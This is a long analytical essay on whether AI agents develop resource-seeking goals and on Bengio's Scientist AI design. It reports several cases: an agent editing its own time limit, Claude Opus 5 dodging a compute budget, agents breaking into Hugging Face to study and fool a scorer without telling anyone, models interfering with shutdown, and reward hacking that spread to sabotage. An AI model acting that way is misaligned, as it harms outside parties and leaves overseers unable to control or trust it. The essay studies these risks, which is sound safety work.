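A language model's training text includes many people who want things, such as scientists who write about competing for grants, asking for more telescope time and defending their laboratories from closure. If a prompt describes a researcher who is running out of computing time, a likely continuation is that the researcher tries to get more. The model can write that continuation without any goal of its own. If a scaffold, the software that turns the model's output into actions, then carries it out, the result is much the same as if the model had the goal of getting more computing time.

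Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate people will plausibly also imitate human drives, including self-preservation, and that what the model says may not reveal them. Models can also learn unwanted behavior from flawed demonstrations. ROME's developers found that a noticeable share of their expert demonstrations passed the tests but contained errors, which risked teaching the agent to pass tests instead of solving problems.

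Testing a model before any reinforcement learning is one way to look for the effect of imitation. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using saved copies of OLMo-3, an open language model. They measured how often it showed instrumental behaviour, which covers self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight. The rate was already 25.0% when the model had learned only from text and worked examples. A larger version, with 32 billion parameters, showed a rate of 35.53% at the same stage.

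Rewards given to OLMo-3 can't explain those figures, so something in the material it imitated probably does. That could be human ambition, but developers also often take worked examples from other language models, which may themselves have been trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers could test this better by training two models on the same text, removing descriptions of people seeking power or resources for one of them, and comparing how the models behave.

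### Many steps in a scaffold

A scaffold can turn a model that has no goal of its own into part of an agent, as in the OTS167 example. The longer the agent runs, the more obstacles it meets, such as a full disk or an exhausted budget. People in the model's training text usually try to get round obstacles, so the model will often suggest ways to get round them too.

An agent's rules can also drop out of its context during a long run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so many scaffolds periodically replace the record of earlier steps with a summary. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a rule such as "use only the computers assigned to you", the rule has only a 36% chance of remaining after 20 summaries. The goal is less likely to disappear because nearly every step refers to it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a paper on long agent tasks, cites a study by Shiyang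 Chen of how such summaries erase safety constraints.

It also cites a 2025 experiment by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, who gave agents a goal and then put them under pressure from competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All the models drifted to some extent, but they drifted towards other goals present in their surroundings, so the experiment doesn't show that long tasks make agents gather resources.

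In the best-known case in automated research, from 2024, Sakana set a time limit for its AI Scientist's experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Sakana used existing language models and did not reward them for finishing experiments. The model was told that time had run out, and it could edit the file containing the limit. A programmer with a slow program might well have made the same change, so the incident is better explained by where Sakana put the limit than by any drive for computing time.

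*RSIGym* (2026) describes a more deliberate case, from experiments in which research agents try to build better AI systems within a fixed budget. During one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a way to call language models without the cost counting against the budget. The rules allowed it to learn from only one model, but it sent requests to about 14. Fifteen requests succeeded, costing about $0.06 in total, before a monitoring program flagged the activity and the researchers stopped the run.

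The amount was trivial, but Opus 5 had also checked its balance before and after the requests to see whether they were free. An agent could do the same with much more money at stake. The case doesn't show how much of this behavior came from the scaffold, because Opus 5's training may already have taught it to test limits like this.

### Choosing the predictor that turned out to be right

A predictor takes no actions that could earn a reward, but its developers still have to choose between versions of it. If they choose by how accurate each version's forecasts turn out to be, they may favour versions whose forecasts make the world easier to predict.

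Suppose a company deploys 20 versions of a predictor, each advising different laboratories, and after a year keeps the most accurate one. Some of the laboratories' projects have a 50% chance of success if carried out. An honest version predicts 50% and gets a logarithmic scoring penalty of 1 bit per project. Another version predicts 2%, and the laboratories believe it and cancel the projects, so all of them fail. Its penalty is only −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.03 bits, per project. The company keeps the second version, even though its forecasts came true only because the laboratories believed them.

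The winning version didn't have to plan this. But if the company makes 20 variations on it and repeats the contest every year, later versions may steer laboratories towards experiments whose results are easiest to forecast, such as those on well-studied organisms. The contest could also favour versions that lead laboratories to collect more data. If one version's vague answers lead laboratories to buy more sensors, it will have better data the next year and will probably make better forecasts.

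The problem doesn't arise if the company scores every version on results that were fixed before any version made a forecast. Bengio and colleagues therefore want training never to select future predictors based on what happened after earlier ones were deployed.

The evidence for this effect comes mainly from simulation. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues simulated a system that recommends content to users. When they trained several recommenders side by side and repeatedly copied the best performers, the recommenders improved their scores partly by changing the users. Simulated users are much simpler than a community of scientists, and there seems to be no documented case of a scientific predictor developing this behavior.

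### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek resources more as training goes on. In OLMo-3, Alparslan and colleagues found that instrumental behaviour rose from 25.0% to 46.1% after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for the larger version, it fell from 35.53% to 22.37%. Testing OLMo-3 only at step 200 would have suggested that the training nearly doubled the behaviour, although the full run roughly halved it.

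OLMo-3's rewards came from automatic checks on its answers. A model solving a mathematics problem, for instance, gets no extra reward for obtaining money or access. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning generally encourages models to seek resources. It doesn't test what happens when more resources would raise the score, which is the case that matters most for a research agent.

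*SysAdmin* (2026) found little power-seeking by models doing computer administration. Several models completed 2,800 tasks in total, and a language model judged whether they had shown behaviour such as acquiring resources, increasing their autonomy or protecting themselves. It flagged 51 tasks (1.82%). Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, which lowers the rate to 1.43%. The judge readily detected power-seeking when the researchers explicitly prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, so the low rate doesn't seem to result from missing obvious cases, though the judge might still miss subtle ones.

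Even a rate of 1.43% could matter for a company that runs many agents. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks is 76%.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had rewarded either. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. So rewarding a shortcut can change how a model behaves elsewhere, but doesn't always. The experiment dealt more with sabotage and deception than with acquiring resources.

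### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were looking for

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

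OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a target program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that such an attack is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across other agents, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

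Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Much of their later work went into understanding the scorer or finding ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find clues there.

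The agents attacked another company for information that, as far as METR could tell, they didn't need. OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check they were worried about, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

METR had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
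|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis and didn't have time to check its labels in detail. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the agents' interest in the scorer is clear.

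The agents also looked for things with less obvious uses. Two-thirds looked for infrastructure or credentials they could share, and METR reports that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them. Some hoped to find something interesting and pass it on. One would expect this if access had become useful to them as a means before they knew exactly what they would use it for.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the others learn about the scorer. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never watch the scorer at work. Several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had ended. Many of those that took such risks thought they had already failed. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behaviour.

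The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One decided not to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it thought this was manipulative. In its search, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person what was going on, and none of those agents told anyone.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June had somewhat reassured METR. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report open cheating, the company would probably also notice more dangerous behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. The July incident weakens this reassurance. According to METR's August report, OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message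 boards in training since May.

### Unintended goals or shortcuts

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (11 September 2026), Bengio traced incidents like this one to how companies train their models. Models first learn to imitate people who are pursuing goals, and are then trained with rewards that don't always specify what the companies want. For instance, a model can flatter or deceive human raters. After training, a model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming.

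He thinks such a system can come to pursue learning about the world as an instrumental goal, though nobody gave it that goal. He expects the misbehaviour to get worse as models grow, because a larger model trained for longer is better at finding ways to reach its goals. He presents these explanations as hypotheses. He uses "seeks" as shorthand, as people do when they say that a plant seeks sunlight.

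A sceptic can explain the same incidents without assuming that the agents had any lasting desire for knowledge or power. On this view, the agents took shortcuts on their tasks, some of which were impossible. METR's findings mostly fit this explanation, because the agents focused on the scorer as a way to pass their tests. The low rate in *SysAdmin* also suggests that models seldom seek power when they have ordinary work to do.

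Shutdown experiments offer some support as well. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that several models had interfered with a shutdown to finish their tasks. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) cites a response by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. But Schlatter and colleagues later found that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, so ambiguity can't explain every case.

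The two readings overlap. Bengio doesn't claim that the agents want knowledge for its own sake, and a sceptic can agree that training made them too determined to pass tests. But the readings lead to different predictions about what happens once extra knowledge or resources no longer help with the task. An agent taking a shortcut should stop looking for them, while one that has acquired a broader goal should continue, even in unrelated tasks and when doing so lowers its score.

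An experimenter could test this by giving agents a mixture of solvable and impossible tasks, and access to extra computing power or information about the scorer. In half the runs these extras would help, and in the other half the agent would know that they couldn't. On the sceptical reading, agents would seek the extras almost only when they help. If agents also collected them when they knew the extras couldn't help, or after submitting an answer, that would support Bengio's view. Repeating the test on the model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the training caused this behaviour.

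If agents sought resources as rarely as in *SysAdmin*, such a test would need roughly 1,600 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A developer could manage that, but outsiders rarely have the earlier copies of a model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of future incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs led to the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover either question.

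For now, the sceptical reading explains most of what the agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. It explains ROME's mining less well, because mining was not a shortcut to anything the agent had been asked to do. Even so, a habit copied from training data would account for the mining without a lasting desire. Whether agents have such desires matters for predicting what future agents will do.

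None of these incidents happened in a working laboratory. The two closest to real science, the AI Scientist's edited time limit and Opus 5's free model calls, happened in machine-learning research that developers had set up to test automation. Robin, Co-Scientist and the robotic laboratories do not seem to have produced any similar cases. People chose or approved most of those systems' experiments, and the systems had few ways to obtain more equipment. Their record is therefore little evidence of how an agent would behave if a laboratory trained it on its own results and let it order its own supplies.

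## Proposing experiments with a system that only predicts

Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, is designed to keep the sources of unintended goals, such as rewards and imitated human drives, away from the part of the system that does the scientific reasoning. That part would only estimate probabilities. People, or code that people can inspect, would use the estimates to choose experiments.

### From pure theorist to proposing experiments

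The original version of Bengio's post, from 7 May 2023, described a system that people could ask for experiments to speed up discovery. People would decide whether to run the experiments, and the system would not have "knowledge seeking as an explicit goal". When Bengio revised the post, he dropped that passage and made the system a pure theorist. He also divided the work between two neural networks, one that generates theories in proportion to their posterior probability and another that answers questions by averaging over those theories. He called the second network the "AI Agent" because someone could ask it how to reach a goal and then do whatever it answered.

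In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues kept both networks, described the whole design as non-agentic and reintroduced the experiments. They reasoned that choosing an informative experiment requires only probabilities, which the two networks already supply.

### How the experiment generator works

There are too many possible experiments for a program to score them all. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose an experiment generator, a network that learns from simulated results to write informative experiments. The training has six steps.

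1. An early version of the generator suggests an experiment, such as breaking the MELK gene and then giving OTS167. At this stage it also tries suggestions that it doesn't yet rate highly.
2. The theory network draws a relevant theory from the posterior, for example that the drug acts through MELK.
3. The question-answering network draws a result, assuming that the theory is true and that someone runs the experiment. Here the result might be that the edited cells need far more of the drug.
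4. Ordinary code divides the probability of that result under the theory by its average probability across all the theories, and takes the logarithm.
5. Another network, the estimator, reads the description of the experiment and learns to predict this logarithm.
6. The generator trains on the estimator's scores until it mostly writes experiments that score well.

People then run or simulate some of the proposals and add the results to the data, which changes the probabilities of the theories.

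The fifth step works because a network that minimises its squared error learns to predict the average of the numbers it is trained on, and the average of these logarithms is the expected information gain. Single simulations can be very noisy. Experiment B from the earlier example has an expected gain of 0.029 bits, but each simulation gives either 0.26 or −0.32. Averaging about 100 simulations reduces the typical error to the size of the gain itself. The estimator can use fewer for each experiment, since what it learns about one carries over to similar ones.

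A generator that searches for high scores will also find experiments that the estimator overrates, much as a program choosing the best of 96 identical wells will pick one whose reading was high by chance. Laboratories could catch many of these errors by calculating the gain directly for the few proposals they are seriously considering. A direct calculation would not catch a mistake in the theories, because it relies on the same theories as the estimator.

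### What a GFlowNet does

The experiment generator would be a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a reward. Here, the reward is the experiment's estimated information gain.

This is like water that enters at the start of a design and divides at every choice, so that each finished design receives an amount equal to its reward. Suppose the generator makes two choices, and the finished designs have these invented rewards.

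| Break the MELK gene? | Give the drug? | Reward | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.50 | 79% |
| Yes | No | 0.10 | 16% |
| No | Yes | 0.03 | 5% |
| No | No | 0 | 0% |

Designs that break the gene account for 0.60 of the total reward of 0.63, so the generator breaks it 95% of the time. It then gives the drug with a probability of 0.50/0.60, or 83%. Breaking the gene reveals little by itself, but the GFlowNet gives that step a high probability because it leads to complete designs with high rewards. People therefore have less need to write out each multi-step plan as a single proposal.

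The network starts with rough estimates of the flows. It then builds many designs and adjusts them until the flow into each unfinished design matches the flow out of it and the flow into each finished design matches its reward. Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, because doubling them all leaves each design's share unchanged. This makes the method useful for theories too. A theory's reward is its prior probability multiplied by how well it explains the data, and the GFlowNet doesn't need the sum over all theories, which is the part of Bayes' rule that is usually infeasible to calculate exactly.

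Sampling in proportion to the reward gives more variety than always taking the best design. In the Gemini and Maria project, nearly all of the first 384 experiments shared the same fault, and a little more variety would have helped. But if weak experiments greatly outnumber good ones, they can make up most of the proposals. If 100 experiments would each yield 0.5 bits and a million would each yield 0.001, the good ones have a total reward of 50 and the weak ones 1,000, so only about 5% of the proposals would be good. Squaring the rewards before sampling raises this to 96%. Bengio and colleagues note that adjustments of this general kind can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser, although stronger adjustments also reduce variety.

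A GFlowNet can also miss good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The network can predict from the terrain where another peak might be, but only visiting every spot would guarantee that it had found them all. They suggest giving the network every theory that scientists have already proposed so that it doesn't miss those. It could still miss theories that nobody has thought of, as human scientists could.

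### Learning what is true from what people write

A proposed experiment is only as good as the probabilities used to choose it. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe how the predictor should learn these probabilities. A program would first turn every source into statements that are definitely true or false. It would record measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as claims that someone made, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would become the fact that the Society stated this in 2025.

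During training, the predictor has to explain why people made these claims, and one possible explanation for each must be that the claim is true. A component called the Explainer generates other possible causes, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. After training, people can ask whether a claim is true instead of asking what someone would say about it.

The MELK papers show why this matters for choosing experiments. Suppose 12 papers report that cancer cells need MELK, and each would report this with a probability of 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds by 1.5¹², or about 130, which turns an even chance into 99% and makes a further test look pointless. But suppose the papers share a technique and, if cancer cells don't need MELK, there is a 50% chance that a flaw in it gives each paper the same 0.9 probability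 of reporting that they do. Then the 12 papers don't quite double the odds, and an even chance becomes about two-thirds, so a test with a different technique is well worth running.

The predictor might not learn the intended distinction and might instead treat "X is true" as meaning something like "experts would agree with X", especially in fields with few direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues reply that one real fact can account for papers, translations, measurements and disagreements that would otherwise each need their own explanation. They treat this as an assumption to test, for instance by asking the predictor about the same claim as a fact and as a quotation, in several wordings and languages. They also specify what the program that converts the sources must do, but they don't give an algorithm for it.

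They don't want to start from an existing language model either, because it could bring human drives with it. That rules out the most obvious shortcut to a capable system, though they suggest that experiments that start from a language model could provide early evidence about the approach.

### Training that ignores consequences

Even an accurate predictor could become dangerous if training favoured its forecasts for their effects. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. Developers fix the dataset before a training run, and the score measures only how far the predictor is from the posterior for those data. No part of training may reward, rank or select a predictor for what its answers cause or are expected to cause. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and the earlier contest between 20 deployed predictors. The predictor may still learn to forecast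 consequences, such as how many patients a drug would harm, but it gets no reward for a good outcome.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version based on symmetry. For any swap of future events that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its swapped copy exactly alike.

Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of moving up anywhere between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could steer the number towards 5 by announcing 75% below 5 and 25% above it. Its mirror image would steer the number towards −5 by announcing 75% below −5 and 25% above it. Neither future is more likely beforehand, so training is no more likely to produce one of these predictors than the other. A predictor that treats positive and negative numbers as mirror images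 can't steer reliably to 5, because if it pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down at −3, away from 5.

Steering towards 0 is unchanged by reflection, so the symmetry doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues accept that the requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they haven't worked out exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain rule.

The 2025 experiment generator doesn't seem to fit the plain rule, because it learns from the predicted effect of running an experiment. In the 2026 design it would presumably belong to the scaffold, where code is allowed to select for consequences if the criteria are explicit and people audit them. If so, the safety argument for the predictor doesn't cover the part that proposes experiments.

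### The bound on dangerous predictors

The 2026 argument bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. People first choose a harm to avoid, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers.

Next, imagine sorting all possible predictors into bands by their training error, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's numbers are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band. Then, at every point in training,

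P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The bound holds because, within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the starting share, and the starting share is at most R_shell. The average over all bands is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion instead, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

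Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The predictor would have to wrongly judge all 10,000 turns safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C_bad to be modest because training has no signal that points towards harm.

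The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network uses the same parameters to produce all its answers, so its errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in 1,000 can't recognise gradual manipulation, and that flaw causes all 10,000 errors, then one predictor in 1,000 is dangerous. The paper's appendix allows for something like this, warning that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little effect on training error.

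No one has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Testers could disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm it. Sampling random networks is unlikely to help much, because developers would use predictors from the accurate bands and hardly any random networks predict well. In a July announcement, LawZero (2026), the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, described the chance of a dangerous predictor as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. That summary is fair only if it includes the conditions, because the reasons for thinking that the two factors are small are informal.

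The paper has a fallback argument for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. If the predictor gets close enough to the posterior, it is as safe as the posterior, whatever happened during training. This still assumes the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, which could be false if the data don't reveal a hazard. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on the predictor.

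In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave another reason to expect honest theories. A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and every extra bit halves its prior probability, so 10 bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. But the theory would make up for this penalty if it made each of 10 observations twice as likely as a theory without the agenda did. The penalty therefore works only against agendas that don't help explain the data.

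### Whether information gain is still a goal

If people run whatever experiments the generator proposes, they may seem to have built a knowledge-seeking agent that acts through them. One test is whether the generator would change its proposals to get around people's decisions. An agent would, because it chooses actions for their effects.

The generator's score is calculated as if the experiment will be run, so winning approval doesn't raise it. Suppose one experiment would yield 0.5 bits but has only a 20% chance of approval, and another would yield 0.3 bits and has an 80% chance. The generator gives the first a higher score. An agent scored on the information it obtained would expect 0.1 bits from the first and 0.24 from the second, so it would propose the second. It could raise its expected score further by making the first experiment look more acceptable than it was.

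This difference would disappear if developers retrained the generator using a score for how much information its proposals actually produced. They might well want to, since this would reduce the number of proposals that nobody runs. But persuasive or misleading wording could then raise the score.

The generator can also write a long plan as one experiment, and more equipment usually yields more information. It might propose using dozens of sequencing machines for the same reason that the agent with a one-year horizon collected 91 extra instruments. Bengio and colleagues also recognise that a proposed experiment could include tampering with the sources of information, and they would exclude such experiments from the start. The generator can't carry out any of these proposals itself, so people have a chance to refuse them, but they would lose that chance if a robot always ran the top proposal.

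### Results that return to training

Each experiment adds to the data for the next training run, so a predictor's answers influence what its successor learns from. Bengio and colleagues allow this if the results enter a later, larger dataset as ordinary records and do not feed back into the run that produced the predictor. The current predictor then gets no reward for influencing the new data, and its successor is rewarded for explaining the results, whatever they are.

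Choosing experiments based on earlier results doesn't by itself bias the posterior. Bayes' rule remains valid as long as the update includes every result, the choice depends only on recorded information, and one of the theories is right. The posterior can be misleading if the laboratory records only its successes, or if all the theories are wrong and the program never chooses the experiment that would reveal this. The safety argument also assumes that nobody has arranged the data or the prior to steer the predictor's conclusions.

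Developers could still select a predictor for its consequences, even if every training run had followed the rule. After a year, a company will know which version led to the most discoveries, and it might keep that version for that reason. Choosing a version by its accuracy on older data would avoid this, but the company might then have to drop its most useful version, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had done so.

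### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts influence their own outcomes without any intention behind them. Suppose funders will back a clinical trial only if the predictor gives it a better than even chance of recruiting enough patients. With their money the chance is 90%, and without it the chance is 10%. A forecast of 90% would be accurate, and so would a forecast of 10%. The requirement for a consistent forecast q is

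q = P(success | the system announces q)

and here both numbers meet it. Sometimes no number does. If any forecast above 50% makes the trial's staff relax, so that the chance falls to 30%, and any other forecast makes them work harder, so that it rises to 70%, every announcement will be wrong by at least 20 percentage points.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This prevents the system from choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts, but the answer may not be the one the funders need, because they will see the forecast. And if the imagined situation contradicts the data, the probability is undefined and training can't determine the answer.

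The 2026 design has the predictor estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. The scaffold then either chooses among the consistent forecasts by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less risk of harm, or withholds the forecast. If no forecast is consistent, it can pick the one closest to being consistent. People can inspect the rule, but the choice of forecast still influences what happens. In the funding example, the rule would in effect decide whether the trial goes ahead. Showing the funders both numbers would leave the decision to them.

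Laboratory results are mostly safe from this problem. Cells without MELK respond to OTS167 the same way regardless of the forecast, although a technician who knows the forecast might interpret a borderline result as supporting it. Forecasts have more influence over which experiments people run. If the predictor gives a hypothesis a 1% chance, people may never run the test that would have raised that probability.

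### Dangerous plans

An accurate answer can still be harmful. If someone asks how to cure a cancer quickly, the plan most likely to work may hurt many people. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the system for plans could bring back the risks of agents, because sampling plans that are likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward.

Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary plans that each have a 1% chance of success, and one ruthless plan with a 99% chance. Choosing uniformly at random would pick the ruthless plan about once in 1,000 tries. Choosing in proportion to the chance of success would pick it 9% of the time, and squaring the chances first would raise that to 91%, all without any wish to harm anyone. Sharpening the probabilities in this way makes a GFlowNet's experiments more informative, but it would also make its plans more ruthless if it were rewarded only for success.

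The 2026 predictor gives only probabilities for statements, so a plan would have to come from a person or another component. This helps because people could write several plans and ask how likely each is to cause various harms. But an experimental protocol is also a plan, and the experiment generator writes protocols. A commenter on Bengio's 2023 post asked whether the system could write large programs that people would run after a quick look. Long protocols raise the same worry, since a reviewer can miss a dangerous step even if nobody tried to hide it. The 2025 design therefore has the guardrail check proposed experiments for harm.

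### Tools against agents

In 2012, before the Scientist AI proposal, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how to control an AI that only answers questions, which they called an oracle. Bengio and colleagues say that work on oracles has usually tried to contain a superintelligence that already exists, whereas they want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences.

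In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that tools of this kind will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents can act without waiting for a person, which makes them more useful commercially. They can also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up.

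Bengio and colleagues answer that a scaffold can search, run programs and call tools while the predictor stays unchanged. Tool use is acceptable if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate and the predictor isn't trained to use tools to influence the world. If a trained component selects the tools, developers should reward it for improving the predictor's accuracy, not for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent of this kind to later work.

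The evidence on choosing data partly supports them. In the 20 Questions experiment, GPT-4o identified far more celebrities when ordinary code chose its questions by expected information gain than when the model chose them itself. Robin did almost as well when it followed a fixed sequence as when it could choose its own tools. But networks trained to plan a whole series of experiments have done better than calculations that look only one step ahead, which favours Gwern's view. Agents have the clearest commercial advantage where experiments are quick and human approval is the main delay. AI research is like this, so AI companies would give up the most by using tools instead of agents for their own research.

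A system can learn what causes what from an experiment it didn't run. This answers another objection, that a system can't learn causes by reading because the same observations often fit several causal theories. Bengio himself made this point in the revised post, and it is a reason to run experiments. But a predictor can learn as much from an accurate record of Lin and colleagues' gene editing as it could by doing the editing itself. An agent has the advantage of being able to follow up at once and notice things at the bench that nobody wrote down.

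Bengio and colleagues explain that anyone could turn even a successful tool into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question. Another early commenter thought this step looked tiny. In 2023 Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their developers could prove them safe, and he saw enforcing such rules as a political problem that his design didn't solve.

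### What exists so far

The 2026 paper is theoretical and doesn't report a trained predictor. Researchers have tried parts of the design separately. Edward Hu and colleagues, whose work Bengio and colleagues cite, used a GFlowNet objective to fine-tune language models to sample chains of reasoning. In 2022 Tristan Deleu and colleagues used GFlowNets to sample possible causal structures from data. Neither group tested whether a large predictor trained on claims and facts would be accurate or free of hidden goals.

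LawZero began work in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a favourable magazine article from November 2026. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, or more than C$160 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

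Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. A guardrail evaluates actions that another system has already proposed, so even a very good guardrail would be weak evidence that the same approach can find informative experiments.

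## Limits on which experiments are run and with what resources

A laboratory can limit any system that proposes experiments, whether it is a predictor or an agent. The limits can apply to the experiments, the materials the system orders, the behaviour that training rewards, or the money and equipment the system can use.

### What a harm threshold bounds

A guardrail blocks a proposed experiment whose estimated risk of harm is above a threshold. In Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues measure this risk relative to the risk of giving no answer, so a danger that exists anyway doesn't count against the proposal.

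Suppose a laboratory accepts an experiment only if its chance of causing harm is at most 1 in 10,000. The first plate that Gemini and Maria planned held 384 experiments. If each carried the maximum risk, the chance of at least one causing harm could be as high as 3.84%, the sum of the separate risks. If the risks were independent, it would be 3.77%. Molecule.one's robots can run 12,000 reactions a week. With independent risks at the same limit, the chance of at least one causing harm in a week would be 70%.

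The total risk can also be much lower. If the only danger came from an ingredient shared by all 384 experiments, the chance of anything going wrong on the plate might be little more than 1 in 10,000, but many wells could then go wrong together.

The laboratory can limit the risk of a whole programme by setting a total risk allowance and subtracting the estimated risk of each experiment it accepts. With an allowance of 1% a year, a plate of 384 experiments at 1 in 10 million each would use less than a two-hundredth of it, while a single experiment at 1 in 1,000 would use a tenth. But very low estimates are hard to check. The laboratory would need about 30 million similar experiments without an accident to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a risk is below 1 in 10 million.

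Small risks from answers can add up in the same way. If each answer is allowed to raise the odds of a harm by 10%, a hundred answers in a row could raise them from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.4 to 1. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor using a separate limit that covers the whole deployment.

Some steps are harmful only in combination. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that scores both the immediate hazard of an action and the risk accumulated over the steps so far. The guardrail can allow an action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or the risk comes from accumulation. Such guardrails are hard to evaluate because, according to *SafePred* (2026), existing tests mostly cover immediate violations and leave out delayed or cumulative harm. *CORA* (2026) calibrates a threshold to limit how often an agent operating a mobile phone carries out a harmful action.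 This limit is an average per step, so the expected number of harmful actions still grows with the length of the task.

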